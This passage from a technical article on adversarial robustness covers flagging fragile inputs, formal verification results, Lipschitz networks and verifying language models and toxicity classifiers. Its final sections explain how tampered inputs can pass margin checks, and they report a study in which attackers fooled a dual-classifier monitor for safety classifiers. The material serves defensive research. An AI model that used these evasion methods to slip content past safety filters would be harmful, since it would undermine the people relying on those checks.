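Attacks also fail for ordinary reasons, such as too few steps or an unsuitable step size. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) presents six automatic tests for such failures, each with a suggested repair, and applies the tests to more than 15 models.

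### What to do with a flagged input

Attacking the flagged input is the follow-up that takes the least computation, but it can only prove the input fragile, not stable. A verification program can prove it stable, but the result is inconclusive if the program runs out of time. Marro and Lombardi suggest combining the two. Then only inputs that an attack has shown to be fragile, or that neither method can settle, need a person, a slower and more robust model, or a refusal to classify.

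This makes a score useful even when most of its flags are wrong. In the last row of the base-rate table, a person reviewing the flags would look at 1,837 inputs to find 95 fragile ones and would soon stop paying attention. An automatic attack doesn't depend on anyone's attention, and running it only on the flagged inputs would still avoid 82% of the attacks. Abstaining on every flag reduces the classifier's usefulness the most, since in the first row it would refuse 41% of its inputs.

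### How far formal verification reaches

A verification program starts with the range of values each pixel may take and computes the range of every later quantity in the network. If the predicted class's lead is above zero across its whole computed range, the input is stable.

The two-pixel classifier of cats and dogs shows why this can fail. At a radius of 0.02, x₁ lies between 0.58 and 0.62 and x₂ between 0.38 and 0.42. The cat logit, 4x₁ + x₂, is then at least 2.70, and the dog logit, x₁ + 5x₂, is at most 2.72. These ranges overlap, so the proof fails, although the image is stable. The two extremes can't occur together, because the first requires x₁ to be 0.58 and the second requires it to be 0.62. Better programs track how each quantity depends on the pixels. Here they would bound the gap between the logits, 3x₁ − 4x₂, which is at least 0.06. If the ranges are still too wide, the program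 splits the problem into cases, such as a ReLU unit being on or off, and repeats the calculation for each.

All the leading programs in the 2026 competition work roughly like this. The table shows results for the winner, α,β-CROWN, on networks whose training made them easier to verify. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Proved correct and stable | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
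|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The program settles nearly every case at 8/255, but these networks classify only 57–58% of images correctly. The most robust network in Bunzel's comparison is more accurate than that even under attack. Proofs at the usual radius are thus available mainly for networks that few people would deploy. With a limit of five minutes per image, checking 4,082 flagged images one after another could also take up to two weeks.

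The competition includes larger networks in easier forms. One test uses an image network with 138 million parameters, but some of its problems change only a single pixel. The vision transformers have two or three layers and a radius of 1/255. According to Ladner and colleagues, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. An early prototype gave 955 such answers, and the winner gave one.

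Another approach is to design a network with a known limit L on its slope, so that a single run is enough to compute the guaranteed distance m/L. Most earlier networks of this kind had no more than 32 million parameters and did poorly on large image collections. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends the design to a billion parameters, and accuracy still improves as the networks grow. The approach is promising for new classifiers but doesn't help an operator who already has an ordinary one.

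Language models are harder to verify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) verified the output of a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. On a 355-million-parameter version, the method certified 41.1% of cases, while random sampling suggested that 90.9% were stable. Each case took about 45 minutes. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the main verification techniques still work only on small networks, though it predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

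In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of size by verifying only the last layer of three classifiers that detect toxic text. They collected the internal activations for 10,000 toxic prompts, drew boxes around them, and checked whether the classifier would label every point in each box toxic. In every configuration, at least one box contained a point that the classifier would label harmless. This is limited evidence because the worst point of a box combines the worst value of every coordinate, which real prompts might never produce, and they couldn't turn these points back into text.

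### Why a tampered input can look normal

Calibration uses ordinary inputs, but an adversary may alter an input before anyone computes its score. Small alterations would be easy to catch if the operator knew exact input margins. If an adversary changes an image's class by moving it at most ε, the altered image lies within ε of the original, which has a different class. The altered image is therefore itself fragile at ε.

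This argument fails if the adversary moves the image further. If an image is 0.02 from a flat boundary and the operator checks within a radius of 0.03, an adversary who moves it 0.03 straight across the boundary leaves it 0.01 beyond, where an exact check would flag it. An adversary who moves it 0.06 leaves it 0.04 beyond, and the check finds it stable in its new, wrong class. Marro and Lombardi prove that finding such a point can be extremely hard in the worst case, but they expect it to be easy in practice when the adversary's radius is much larger than the operator's.

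It also fails if the score only approximates the input margin. If the logit gap has a slope of 400 beyond the boundary, an image 0.01 past it has a logit margin of 4 and would pass a threshold of 3. An adversary who knows the score can search for such points within the radius.

Leong tested a related defence for safety classifiers, in which a second classifier scores the same prompt and a large disagreement raises an alarm. Against attackers who ignored the defence, it caught 37 of 49 altered prompts that the first classifier had accepted as safe. When the attacker took the second classifier into account, both scores looked normal for 11 of 20 prompts. In a further test, the defence stopped the attack on 70% of prompts with one pair of classifiers but only 30% with another. The samples are small, and the attacker had full access to the models, which an outsider might not have. Monitoring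 the distribution of scores would not help much, because one altered prompt in a window of 100 changes the compared shares by at most one percentage point.
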